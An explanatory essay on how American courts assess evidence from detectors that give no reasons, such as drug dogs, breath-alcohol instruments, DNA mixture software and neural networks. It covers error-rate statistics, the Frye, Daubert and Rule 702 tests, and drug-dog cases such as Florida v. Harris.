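# How courts accept evidence from detectors that cannot explain themselves

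## What a court needs to know about a detector that gives no reasons

An opaque detector is a dog, person, instrument or program that gives a result without reasons a court can check. Courts have relied on such detectors for decades. Police dogs sniff cars for drugs, instruments estimate the alcohol in a driver's breath, programs calculate whether a suspect's DNA is part of a mixture, and examiners compare fingerprints or cartridge cases by eye. Judges rely on indirect grounds for trusting these detectors: certification tests, studies of error rates, official approval and calibration of instruments, records of past use, and inspection by the opposing side. The same grounds could also be used to certify artificial intelligence (AI) systems, many of which their developers cannot fully explain.

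### A dog, a breath reading and a DNA statistic

In June 2006 a sheriff's dog named Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle of Clayton Harris's truck in Florida. The officer searched the truck and found none of the five drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. Justice Kagan recounts the stop in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court's opinion on drug-dog alerts. A court cannot learn from the alert alone which drug Aldo smelled, how much of it there was, whether any was still there, or whether the handler had unknowingly prompted him. Kagan explains in a footnote (FindLaw text) that a detection dog recognizes "an odor, not a drug". A package inside the door and a trace left by a user's hand can produce the same alert.

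A breath-alcohol instrument prints a number but doesn't show whether it mistook acetone for drinking alcohol, or measured alcohol lingering in the mouth instead of air from deep in the lungs. Roth (2017), in *Machine Testimony*, cites a Virginia case in which an Intoxilyzer 5000 reported .22 grams of alcohol per 210 liters of breath. The appeals court called the machine "the sole source of the test results". A breath reading is a software calculation, as *Risks of Evidentiary Software* points out, so jurors can't look at it the way they can look at a fingerprint on a door handle.

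A program for DNA mixtures prints a likelihood ratio, for example that the mixture is a million times more probable if the suspect contributed to it than if a stranger did. That figure depends on programmers' choices about how strong a signal must be to count as a genetic marker and not noise, how often markers go missing or stray DNA gets in, and which population supplies the frequencies. The printout need not show any of these choices. Roth adds that testers have trouble checking the figure itself. They can find out whether a program wrongly includes someone they know did not contribute, but a program that rarely makes that mistake could still print ratios that are off by orders of magnitude.

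The dog handler, the instrument's operator and the laboratory analyst can testify about what they did, but none of them made the finding, so their testimony helps less than one might expect. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, accept that an analyst may run an automated system without understanding it in depth, once others have shown that it works and what its limits are. Such an analyst may not be qualified to explain the research behind it. Their guide is a chapter of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), which American judges use to manage technical cases.

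### Why the reasons are missing

The reason a detector gives no explanation determines what a court can do about it. A dog is unable to explain its alert, so a court order would not help. The handler can testify to the dog's training and to the behavior he took for an alert, but this is evidence about the dog, not its reasons. Human pattern examiners are harder to classify because they can answer questions, but a judgment made by eye leaves no steps that someone else could repeat.

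Proprietary software is opaque because its owner withholds the source code (the program as its programmers wrote it) as a trade secret. The developers understand how the program works or can look it up in the code, so a court that wants reasons can order disclosure.

Disclosing a trained neural network may achieve little. The network consists of a very large set of numbers adjusted by training on examples, and a person who has all of them still may not be able to trace how it reached a particular result. Roth, in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, therefore separates secrecy from the problem of deep neural networks, which greater transparency does not solve. Kaye and Stern give an example of a hidden mistake. During the pandemic, researchers rushed to train programs to diagnose COVID-19 from chest scans. Many unwittingly used a dataset whose examples of patients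 without COVID were scans of children, so the programs learned to identify children. Testing the programs on more scans from the same collection would not have exposed the mistake.

The article *How the machine thinks* similarly divides the opacity of algorithms such as spam filters and credit scores, though it does not cover dogs. Its three causes are deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and machine learning itself. Illiteracy matters in a courtroom because source code is no use to a defendant who cannot read it or pay somebody who can. The causes can also combine. A company can keep a neural network secret, and the network may remain opaque even if a judge orders its release. The case for trusting dogs and neural networks therefore rests mostly on testing them from the outside, though the case for trusting secret code need not.

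### What the court wants the result for

How reliable a detector has to be depends on what the court will do with the result. The least demanding use is to justify a search. American police generally need probable cause to search a car, which Justice Kagan describes as a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court refuses to put a number on this, and holds that finer standards, such as preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) or proof beyond a reasonable doubt, have no place in the decision. So an alert can presumably justify a search even when the car is more likely clean than not, though the Court has never said how much more likely.

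Admission at trial is a different decision, in which the judge asks whether the jury may hear the result at all. With expert evidence, that mostly means asking about the method. According to Roth, judges generally admit machine evidence once validation studies show a low error rate and the underlying principles are sound. Some scientists want a numerical limit on errors. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel that advised President Obama, examined methods that compare features such as fingerprints and bullet marks. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) states that such a method should wrongly declare a match in fewer than 5% of comparisons between samples from different sources, and perhaps in far fewer. This scientific advice does not bind judges. If the judge admits the evidence, the jury still decides how much weight to give it, and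 the opponent can keep challenging it in front of them.

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but that standard applies to the whole case, so a detector does not have to meet it alone unless the prosecution has little other evidence. Roth suggests that courts might require corroboration for certain risky machines, or for results that fall within a margin of error. A breath reading just above the legal limit would be an obvious candidate for corroboration.

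One detector can therefore be good enough to open a trunk and far too weak to convict the driver.

### Measuring a detector from outside

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the detector. A tester who has hidden cocaine in one of ten cars knows which car it is in, but an officer at the roadside usually doesn't know whether a car contains drugs, which is part of why the Supreme Court preferred controlled tests to field records in *Florida v. Harris*. Ground truth also depends on the question. Aldo, the dog in that case, may have been right if the question is whether the odor of methamphetamine was on the door handle, but he was wrong if it is whether the drug was in the truck.

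Sensitivity is the share of cases with the target present in which the detector reports it. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the target in which the detector reports it anyway. To measure both, a tester needs some cars that contain the target and some that don't. Neither rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of all examined cases in which the target is present. A court that has a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be correct. That is the predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, and it depends on the base rate.

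Suppose a dog sniffs 1,000 cars, of which 5% carry drugs. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false positive rate is 10%.

| | Dog alerts | Dog does not alert | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in the car | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No drugs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The dog is right about nine out of ten cars, whether they are loaded or clean. Yet only 45 of its 140 alerts (32%) are correct. Clean cars outnumber loaded ones nineteen to one, so wrongly alerting to one in ten clean cars produces the other 95 alerts.

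The likelihood ratio expresses how much the alert itself is worth. It is the number of times more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. For an alert it equals sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. Bayes' rule, the theorem that combines new evidence with what one believed before, takes a simple form in odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

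Before the sniff, the odds that a car carries drugs are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The alert multiplies those odds by 9, giving 9 to 19, which is a probability of 9/28, or 32% again. With the same dog, the predictive value is 8% if one car in a hundred carries drugs, 50% if one in ten does, and 90% if half do. Police do not usually pick cars at random. Harris was shaking and breathing fast, and he had an open beer in the cup holder. If drivers who show such signs are more likely to carry drugs, the base rate is higher among the cars that dogs sniff.

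A low false positive rate is not enough either, because low sensitivity also weakens a positive result, as Kaye and Stern note. A dog that alerts to 5% of clean cars but only 20% of cars with drugs has a likelihood ratio of 4. Its alert is weaker evidence than that of a dog that alerts to 10% of clean cars and 90% of cars with drugs, which has a likelihood ratio of 9.

The most common mistake is to read the likelihood ratio as the odds that the hypothesis is true. Kaye and Stern illustrate the difference with a case where the blood at the crime scene and the defendant's blood are both type A, which 42% of the population has. This match is a little more than twice as probable if the blood is the defendant's than if it came from a random stranger. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now put the chance that the blood is the defendant's at 70%. Someone who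 started at odds of 1 to 10 should put it at about 19%, so the blood is still probably not the defendant's, even though the match is evidence that it is.

Even a very large likelihood ratio must be combined with the prior odds. PCAST reports that some statisticians would set those odds at 1 to 100,000 for a match found by searching a database of 100,000 samples. A likelihood ratio of one million then gives odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. That is strong evidence, but it leaves about a 9% chance of error, not the one in a million that a juror might infer from the ratio.

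Bayes' rule requires a starting probability but does not supply one. PCAST concedes that people may hold very different prior beliefs and that many jurors may not follow the calculation. Some commentators would therefore give the jury the measured error rates and let it weigh them informally against the other evidence, such as two witnesses who place the defendant 1,000 miles away. This avoids arguing over a starting probability, but jurors can still neglect the base rate.

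### What a perfect test score proves

All of these calculations treat the error rates as known, but the rates have to be estimated from a limited number of trials. If a dog checks 20 blank cars without a false alert, the natural estimate of its false positive rate is zero, which is almost certainly too low.

If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no false alert in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is one in twenty, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For n = 20, it is 13.9%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the upper limit after n trials without an error is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For 20 trials the shortcut gives 15%, which is slightly too high, but it becomes more accurate as n grows. In PCAST's examples, no false positives in 25 tests is still consistent with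 an error rate of roughly 1 in 9, and for none in 100 tests, four standard methods give upper limits between 1.9% and 3.2%. By the exact formula, a tester needs 59 trials without an error to bring the limit below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%.

The rule is familiar in medicine. The Canadian statistician Hanley set it out in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far. *Rule of three and the Chebyshev inequality* (2023) gives the equivalent rule for an unbroken run of n successes, where the lower limit on the success rate is 1 − 3/n. A dog that finds all 20 hidden packets has therefore shown a sensitivity of at least about 85%. This test doesn't measure false alerts, so the tester also needs to run the dog on cars with nothing hidden in them.

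The upper limit is the highest false positive rate at which a clean run would not be very surprising, not a best guess at the rate. With the 13.9% limit from the earlier example, only about 25% of alerts would be correct, but that is a pessimistic case. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious bounds may backfire when used in further calculations. They prefer to combine the test result with whatever else is known about the error rate, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can conflict. If every error rate is considered equally likely before the test on 20 blank cars, the expected false positive rate afterward is 4.5%, and about 51% of alerts would be correct. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral assumption, gives 2.4% and about 67%. Twenty trials are therefore too few to settle whether most of the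 dog's alerts are correct.

More trials help only if they are independent and resemble the cases the detector will be used on. Walking a dog past the same parked car twenty times does not produce twenty independent trials. A handler who knows which cars contain nothing to detect can unintentionally steer the dog past them. The test cases matter just as much. Kaye and Stern describe a machine-learning study on diagnosing autism that left out the borderline patients, and accuracy fell once the data included them. Roth has the same worry about DNA software, since laboratories often validate it under idealized conditions and then use it most on the degraded or complex mixtures that human analysts find hard to interpret.

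## Frye, Daubert and Rule 702 as tests of expert and machine evidence

The test American judges use to decide whether a jury may hear expert evidence has changed several times since 1923. No version of the test generally requires an explanation of how the expert's method works, though judges have sometimes excluded experts who could not give a convincing one.

### General acceptance

The oldest test comes from James Frye's murder trial, where the defense offered the result of an opaque lie detector based on systolic blood pressure, the pressure when the heart contracts. *Frye's Backstory* (2014) tells the story of the detector's inventor, the psychologist William Moulton Marston. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the D.C. Circuit summarized the theory that telling the truth takes no effort, while lying takes effort that raises blood pressure through the nervous system. An honest but nervous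 person's pressure would start high and fall during the examination, while a liar's would climb as the questions approached whatever he was hiding.

Frye's lawyers could explain how the test was supposed to work, but that didn't help them. The judges asked what physiologists and psychologists thought of the test, and held that a method must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". They didn't assess the theory or ask how often the test was right. The trial judge had also refused an offer to run the test in front of the jury. That demonstration would have proved little, since the jurors had no independent way to know whether Frye's answers were true.

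Under Frye, a judge can admit evidence from a method that nobody can explain, provided specialists in the relevant field accept the method. But the D.C. Circuit wrote that the field must accept "the thing from which the deduction is made", which could mean either the theory that lying raises blood pressure or the lie detector test based on it. A judge who requires an accepted theory, rather than only an accepted technique, comes close to requiring a known mechanism.

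Most states have since moved to some version of the federal test described below. Maryland did so in 2020 and New Jersey in 2023 for criminal cases. The main states that keep Frye are California, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington, some with their own additions. The District of Columbia's local courts, where Frye began, gave it up in 2016.

### Daubert's five factors

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced *Frye* in federal courts. Trial judges themselves now had to ensure that scientific testimony was relevant and reliable. Justice Blackmun suggested that they consider whether the theory or technique can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate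 is, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

How a method works is not among the factors *Daubert* lists, and a judge can ask about the error rate of a dog or a neural network as easily as that of a chemist. Blackmun's own example was an opaque method, identifying voices by comparing visual patterns of recorded speech. He cited an appeals court that had surveyed studies of how often examiners using it err. *Daubert* might therefore seem to put how well a method performs above how it works.

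In Daubert, Justice Blackmun told judges to focus "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate", and a detector that produces only conclusions leaves them little methodology to examine. In a footnote, he distinguished consistent results from scientific validity, meaning that a principle supports what it is supposed to show, and he required validity. For example, he wrote that the phases of the moon can help prove that a night was dark, but a full moon doesn't help prove that someone behaved irrationally unless there are "creditable grounds supporting such a link".

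A mechanism would supply such grounds. So would a sound study showing that people behave more irrationally under a full moon, even if nobody knew why. *Daubert* is better read as saying that good performance data can be enough without a mechanism. Blackmun did not rank one above the other, and called the inquiry flexible.

### The gap between test and case

Mechanism became more important when the U.S. Supreme Court, in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), let judges examine experts' conclusions after all. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked for about eight years, blamed his lung cancer partly on PCBs, toxic chemicals that had contaminated the transformer fluid he worked with. His experts cited studies in which researchers injected massive, concentrated doses of PCBs into the stomachs or abdominal cavities of infant mice, which developed a different type of cancer from Joiner's.

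Four studies of people offered little more support. Two did not attribute the extra lung cancer deaths to PCBs. The third covered workers exposed to a mineral oil and did not mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also eaten toxic rice oil. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". A judge need not accept an opinion that is connected to the data only by the expert's say-so, which lawyers call *ipse dixit*.

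Rehnquist faulted Joiner for never explaining "how and why" his experts could reason from such distant studies to his own illness. The same demand could be hard to meet when an opaque detector is used under conditions in which it hasn't been tested. Suppose a laboratory has tested a DNA program on mixtures from two people and then runs it on a mixture from four. Analysts who understand the program may be able to argue that its calculations still hold, but otherwise they can only test it on four-person mixtures.

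Justice Stevens disagreed with this part of the ruling. Joiner's experts had relied on all the studies taken together, and one of them, the toxicologist Daniel Teitelbaum, testified that he had to "put them all together" in his mind. That reasoning is roughly as hard to inspect as a fingerprint examiner's judgment. Stevens thought weighing the studies together was a respectable method, noted that the Environmental Protection Agency assesses risks similarly, and would have let the jury decide how strong the conclusion was.

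He also pointed out that the majority had not said it would have been wrong to admit the testimony. Appeals courts overturn these rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so two trial judges can reach opposite decisions about the same detector and both can be upheld on appeal.

### The tire analyst and the perfume tester

In *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must also check the reliability of testimony from experts who work mainly from experience and don't claim to be scientists. The expert in that case, Dennis Carlson, had examined a blown-out tire by eye and touch and blamed a defect. Under his rule, a tire separates because of a defect unless it shows at least two of four signs of overloading or underinflation. The tire showed all four to a limited degree, but Carlson considered none of them significant.

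Under questioning, the tire expert could not say whether the tire had traveled more than 10,000 miles, or more than 50,000. Justice Breyer thought a judge could reasonably doubt that an inspection too imprecise to estimate mileage even roughly could interpret tiny differences in tread wear. No one showed that other tire experts used the two-sign rule, and no one cited a paper validating it. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony.

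Carlson's opponents used his own stated reasons against him. They could check his rule against the tire and against his other answers. Opponents can't check the reasoning of a dog or a neural network this way, so a judge has grounds to ask for better test results from it than from an expert who can explain himself.

Breyer wrote only that a judge may sometimes ask how often an engineer's experience-based method "has produced erroneous results". For a perfume tester who can tell 140 odors apart at a sniff, he suggested asking whether others in the field would recognize the tester's preparation as acceptable. The perfume tester is the human expert most like a detection dog. Asking about his preparation is an odd choice, because anyone with a set of numbered vials could measure his error rate directly, and that would be better evidence of his ability than his training is.

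The two sentences are examples, however, and a judge may still ask the perfume tester about errors. Breyer left the choice of questions to the trial judge, provided that experts show in court "the same level of intellectual rigor" as in their ordinary work. That standard depends on how reliable the field is, and Breyer remarked that general acceptance among astrologers would not make astrology reliable. Justice Scalia added that although the *Daubert* factors are "not holy writ", it could be unreasonable to ignore one of them in a particular case. A judge who admitted an opaque detector without asking about its errors would seem to risk acting unreasonably.

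### Rule 702 since December 2023

The governing text in federal court is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, last amended on December 1, 2023. A qualified expert may testify if the party offering the testimony shows the judge that it is "more likely than not" that:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury, or a judge sitting without one, to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
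- (b) the testimony rests on "sufficient facts or data";
- (c) the expert reached it by "reliable principles and methods"; and
- (d) the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the case at hand.

The 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not" to the text, though that burden already applied. Capra (2024), in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, explains that many judges had been leaving paragraphs (b) and (d) to the jury as questions of weight. Capra, a law professor, has served since 1996 as reporter to the committee that drafts the evidence rules. Paragraph (d) used to require that the expert "has reliably applied" the method. The amendment also rewrote that paragraph so that judges would compare the opinion itself with what the method can support.

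The burden applies to the judge's findings and sets no accuracy threshold, so a detector isn't good enough merely because it is right more than half the time. If nobody objects to the testimony, the judge need not make the findings, as the Federal Judicial Center notes in its manual for judges.

In 2016 Eric Lander of PCAST, the presidential science panel, called Capra and asked for official guidance on forensic evidence. With Lander's help, Capra drafted a separate, stricter rule for forensic experts. It would have required empirical studies showing that a method was repeatable, reproducible and accurate for its intended use, and evidence that the particular witness could apply it. The committee rejected the draft because it overlapped with Rule 702, "forensic" had no settled definition, and some members disliked singling out one group of experts.

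A weaker version survived in the committee's explanatory note to the 2023 amendment. Under the note, judges should receive, where possible, an estimate of the method's error rate, based where appropriate on studies of how often the method gives accurate results. The note also discourages forensic experts from claiming 100% certainty when their methods are subjective. For human examiners, the estimates come mainly from black-box studies, which measure how often a method errs without examining how it reaches its answers. The note is the clearest official support for judging a method by its performance, but it is commentary, and "where possible" allows courts to admit a method whose error rate nobody has measured.

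Appeals courts began to enforce the amended rule more firmly in 2025. In May, the full Federal Circuit ordered a new trial on damages in *EcoFactor v. Google*, a patent case about thermostats, because an expert had derived a royalty rate from license agreements that did not support it. In August, the Ninth Circuit in *Engilis v. Monsanto* upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed a weedkiller for a man's blood cancer without reliably ruling out obesity as the cause. The court also rejected a presumption in favor of admission under Rule 702. Both rulings concern gaps between an expert's data and conclusion, as in *Joiner*, and do not settle how a judge should treat a detector with excellent test results and no explanation.

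### Instruments without an expert on their design

Many machine results are never tested under Rule 702, because the party offering them calls no expert to interpret them. Courts can make an expert unnecessary by taking judicial notice, which means accepting a fact as beyond reasonable dispute. New Jersey's Supreme Court did this for police radar in *State v. Dantonio* (1955). After that decision, the prosecution had to show that the police had set up and tested the radar properly, but it no longer needed an electrical engineer to explain why radar works. Legislatures can also remove the need for an expert by statute, as many have for breath-alcohol tests done on officially approved instruments.

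Courts can also assess machine evidence under Federal Rule 901(b)(9), one of the rules on authentication, which require proof that an item is what the party offering it claims. A party can meet the rule by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The proof need only be strong enough for a reasonable jury to accept, a lower standard than the "more likely than not" of Rule 702. On its face, this American rule comes closest to certifying a machine by performance alone, because the description need not explain how the machine works internally.

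Parties seldom rely on Rule 901(b)(9) in disputes that produce written opinions. An essay in the *Texas Law Review*, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, surveys federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 and finds only 19 that discuss authentication under the rule. In two of them, the party offering the evidence had used the rule. In the others, the judge brought it up, or the opponent argued that the other side should have used it. Twelve of the 19 opinions favored admission, at least potentially, and seven went against it. Thirteen mentioned the obvious alternative, a witness who knows the item and can say what it is.

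The sample consists of opinions available on two commercial databases, so it misses routine cases in which nobody objected, which is probably why it contains no scales or blood pressure machines. Almost all the evidence came from phones, computers, GPS units and similar devices. AI was involved in only one case, where it had allegedly helped decrypt and organize messages.

Judges varied widely in what they accepted as proof of accuracy. A federal court in Mississippi found the certificates that came with a UPS truck's tracking data inadequate because they did not address the system's accuracy. In a 2025 case about stolen mail, by contrast, a witness testified about tracking the mail with an Apple AirTag although she was "not familiar with the internal operations of the device". The *Texas Law Review* essay lists this among the cases showing that courts sometimes admit device data without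 an expert. In a dispute over food-benefit transactions, a New York federal court suggested that an algorithm's output would need an expert's report but the underlying data would not.

The law professor Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) because it deals with accuracy, which he considers a question of reliability that doesn't belong in a rule about authenticity. The rules committee agrees that the provision is "an odd fit" but has kept it. For ordinary digital records presented by a lay witness, it may be the only rule that requires anyone to show that the machine works. Proposed Rule 707, which is not yet law, would set stricter conditions for AI output offered without an expert.

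### Why the machine is not a witness

American courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true, because the jury cannot watch the speaker under cross-examination. The federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so most courts hold that a result a machine generates by itself is not hearsay. Most also hold that such a result does not fall under the Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause, which entitles a criminal defendant to face the witnesses against him, because a witness in this sense is a human being.

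In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a laboratory director testified that instruments had found alcohol and the drug PCP in a driver's blood. The technicians who had run the samples did not testify. The Fourth Circuit found no violation of the Confrontation Clause. It reasoned that the finding came from the instruments, and that cross-examining the technicians about it would have been useless because they had no independent knowledge of what was in the blood.

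The Ninth Circuit applied the hearsay rule to Google Earth in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a case about which side of the Mexican border a man was on when agents arrested him. The program had used a set of coordinates to place a marker on a satellite image. The judges held that the marker was not hearsay because no person had placed it, but said a label typed in by hand would be hearsay. They said the authentication rules covered concerns about malfunction, and that under those rules a party facing an objection would have to establish the program's "reliability and accuracy".

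Courts treat a machine's result differently once an analyst vouches for it. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), prosecutors offered a blood-alcohol report through a colleague of the analyst who had signed it, arguing that the analyst had only copied down the machine's number. The Supreme Court disagreed, because he had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal intact and that he had followed the protocol. *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) gave defendants further protection from substitute experts. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), many lower courts now read *Smith* as barring experts from even basing an opinion on an absent analyst's report if the report was made as testimony.

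Under these rulings, the more of the analysis a laboratory automates, the fewer people the defendant has a right to question. Roth objects that a machine's output can contain its designers' mistakes, which cross-examining the operator will not uncover. A defendant who suspects such a mistake has to challenge the machine's accuracy instead, which requires evidence about the machine.

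## Why Florida v. Harris preferred certification tests to field records

The rules on expert evidence decide what a jury may hear, but police usually rely on a dog's alert earlier, to justify a search. The jury may never hear about the alert, because prosecutors can show the drugs themselves. A defendant who thinks the search was unlawful asks the judge to suppress (exclude) what the police found. The judge must then decide whether the alert gave the officer probable cause, and how much proof of the dog's reliability to require. Florida's highest court and the U.S. Supreme Court gave opposite answers in the case of Clayton Harris and the dog Aldo.

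### Two alerts on the same truck

Aldo's handler, William Wheetley of the Liberty County sheriff's office, stopped Harris's truck for an expired license plate. Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle, and Wheetley found 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other supplies for making methamphetamine. Harris admitted that he cooked the drug at home. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped the truck again for a broken brake light. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, but Wheetley found nothing of interest. Neither alert led to a drug that Aldo could detect.

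According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Aldo completed a 120-hour course with another handler in 2004 and received a one-year certificate from Drug Beat, a private company that tests police dogs. Wheetley took a 160-hour course with a different dog. The two teamed up in 2005, took a 40-hour refresher course and then trained for four hours a week. In these exercises, Wheetley hid drugs in some vehicles or buildings but not others. He recorded in monthly logs that Aldo always found the drugs and performed "satisfactorily", the higher of two possible grades, on every training day.

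The certificate had expired the year before the first stop, though Florida law didn't require one. The field record, a log of a dog's alerts in real use and what officers then found, had a larger gap because Wheetley recorded only alerts that led to arrests. Such a log leaves out failures, such as Aldo's second alert on Harris's truck, so nobody can use it to calculate how often an alert leads to drugs.

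### What Florida required

In 2011 the Florida Supreme Court, in *Harris v. State*, held that training and certification alone could not show that a dog was reliable. Prosecutors also had to present:

- an explanation of what the dog's particular training and certification meant;
- field records, including unverified alerts, after which officers found no drugs;
- evidence of the handler's training and experience; and
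- any other objective evidence the officer had about the dog's reliability.

Drug dogs had no uniform standard for training or certification, according to Moses and Rooth's *Florida Drug Sniffing Dogs, Vehicle Searches And Reliability*, a law firm's summary of the ruling. A certificate therefore meant little to a judge without an explanation of how the dog had earned it. The Florida judges wanted field records because many unverified alerts might mean that the handler was cueing the dog, perhaps unknowingly, or that the dog could not tell drugs from the residual odor they leave behind.

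Under this ruling, a dog's alert could never give probable cause to an officer who did not keep full records. The test was demanding, but a Florida appeals court found in *Joe v. State* that prosecutors had met it.

### The argument for controlled tests

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Florida Supreme Court in 2013, partly because it rejected any fixed checklist. Judges assess probable cause from all the circumstances together, and strong proof on one point can make up for a gap on another, as it can with a police informant. Under the Florida court's list, nothing could make up for missing field records. Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, wondered how the Florida court would treat a rookie dog, which would have no field records. Even Harris's lawyer declined to defend a mandatory list, and argued that the Florida court had not imposed one.

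Kagan also objected that field records can hide a dog's misses and exaggerate its false alerts. If a patrol dog fails to alert to a car that contains drugs, the officer usually has no reason to search it, so nobody discovers the mistake. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have been right, because the officer may have overlooked well-hidden drugs or a tiny amount, or the dog may have smelled residual odor.

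In a controlled test, the examiners know where the drugs are and which places are empty, so they can tell whether each response is correct. Kagan called such testing the "better measure of a dog's reliability". She cited guidelines from a scientific working group on detection dogs, which recommended relying on certification and proficiency tests for the same reason.

The Court's argument is sound for sensitivity and the false positive rate, but probable cause concerns the chance that a search will find evidence, which is closer to the predictive value. A controlled test can't supply that figure, because the examiners choose how many cars contain drugs. A complete field record estimates it directly, as the share of alerts after which officers found something. Drugs the dog failed to detect don't change that share, because it counts only alerts. If officers overlook drugs after an alert, the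 share understates how often drugs were present, but it still measures how often searches succeeded.

### How a defendant can answer a certificate

Under *Florida v. Harris*, a judge can presume that a dog's alert gives probable cause if a "bona fide organization" has certified the dog after testing it in a controlled setting. The presumption also applies to an uncertified dog that has recently completed a training program that tested its ability to find drugs. The defendant can cross-examine the handler or call witnesses to argue that the program's standards were too lax or its methods faulty, or to examine how the dog or the handler scored. He can also challenge the particular alert, for example if the officer cued the dog or the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. Field history "may sometimes be relevant", and the judge weighs it with the other evidence. If the defendant does not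 contest the evidence of the dog's reliability, the judge should find probable cause.

At the trial court, Harris's lawyer had questioned the certificate and the two alerts, but not the training. Harris first asked in the U.S. Supreme Court whether the programs had used enough blind testing, in which the handler does not know where the drugs are. The justices refused to consider the objection because he raised it so late. The objection was serious, since Wheetley hid the drugs for the weekly exercises himself and so knew where they were. The ruling leaves open whether a judge who hears this objection in time should discount a test that wasn't blind.

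A full challenge can take a lot of court time and still fail. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ostertag* (2026), the defendant disputed a dog's certification, training, performance and behavior on the day. After five days of testimony, the trial judge found the dog reliable, and the conviction stood.

### Incentives, pass marks and odor

Kagan thought judges could trust police training programs because police have a strong incentive to use effective ones. She reasoned that only accurate dogs let officers find contraband without unnecessary risk or wasted time. That gives police a good reason to avoid dogs that miss drugs, but a weaker one to avoid dogs that alert too readily, because a false alert still gives the officer authority to search and much of the harm falls on the driver. A search can also turn up things drug dogs aren't there to find, such as the methamphetamine ingredients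 in Harris's truck and the pistol in Ostertag's car.

In *R. v. A.M.* (2008), Justice Binnie of the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that a dog that misses half the drugs is better for the police than no dog, but a dog that falsely alerts half the time is a serious concern for the public.

Kagan also set no minimum score. The UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause*, a commentary published the day after the ruling, noted that she had not defined "bona fide" either. Judges had to decide how extensive and realistic the testing must be, in a field without common standards. The law professor Orin Kerr complained that the Court had created a particular test for probable cause after denying that there was one.

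The opinion also sets no standard for how many cars without drugs a dog should sniff in testing. Kagan reports that Aldo always found hidden drugs, but not how often he falsely alerted at cars without them. That count matters because a dog that alerted at every car would also find all the drugs. In *United States v. Bentley* (2015), a federal appeals court accepted a dog that alerted on 93% of its sniffs.

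The Court's choice to judge dogs on detecting odor rather than drugs is harder to justify. The Florida Supreme Court had counted an alert to residual odor as an error. Kagan called this a misunderstanding, because a dog should alert whenever the scent is present, even if the drug is gone. Trainers do teach dogs this way, but an officer needs a fair probability of finding evidence, and is less likely to find any if the odor was left by last week's passenger than if it comes from a package under the seat.

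Kagan replied that "in the usual case" a well-trained dog's alert still makes it fairly probable that police will find drugs or other evidence of a drug crime. That is a factual claim about how often odor lingers in cars that contain no evidence, and she gave no figures for it. Certification tests can't provide those figures if they use only places where drugs are hidden and places that never held any. In such a test, the odor is present only where the drugs are, so even a perfect score is no evidence about cars that still smell of drugs but no longer contain any.

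### Three finds in seven alerts

The Idaho Supreme Court's *State v. Barritt* (2026) applied the rule to a dog with a perfect test score and a much weaker field record. In May 2023 a Canyon County sheriff's dog named Payk alerted at Joshua Barritt's car, and his handler, Deputy Stephen Craig, found methamphetamine inside. To keep his certificate, Payk had to find every hidden drug with no false alerts, and the team had gone through recertification three times in four years. Reports from a fifteen-day period showed that he had alerted at seven of nine vehicles, and officers found drugs or related evidence in three of those seven, or 43%.

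Craig had an explanation for each of the four fruitless searches. In one vehicle he had smelled marijuana himself. Another had several air fresheners, and its driver had a history of marijuana use. The driver of the third said a brother who used the car smoked marijuana. Craig learned nothing useful from the people in the fourth, but local records persuaded him that they had "a long drug history".

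The trial judge accepted these explanations, and on January 29, 2026 the Idaho justices unanimously upheld the search. Barritt had not disputed Payk's training or certificate, or that Payk had smelled drugs on his car. The justices held that a low find rate on its own did not undermine the alert.

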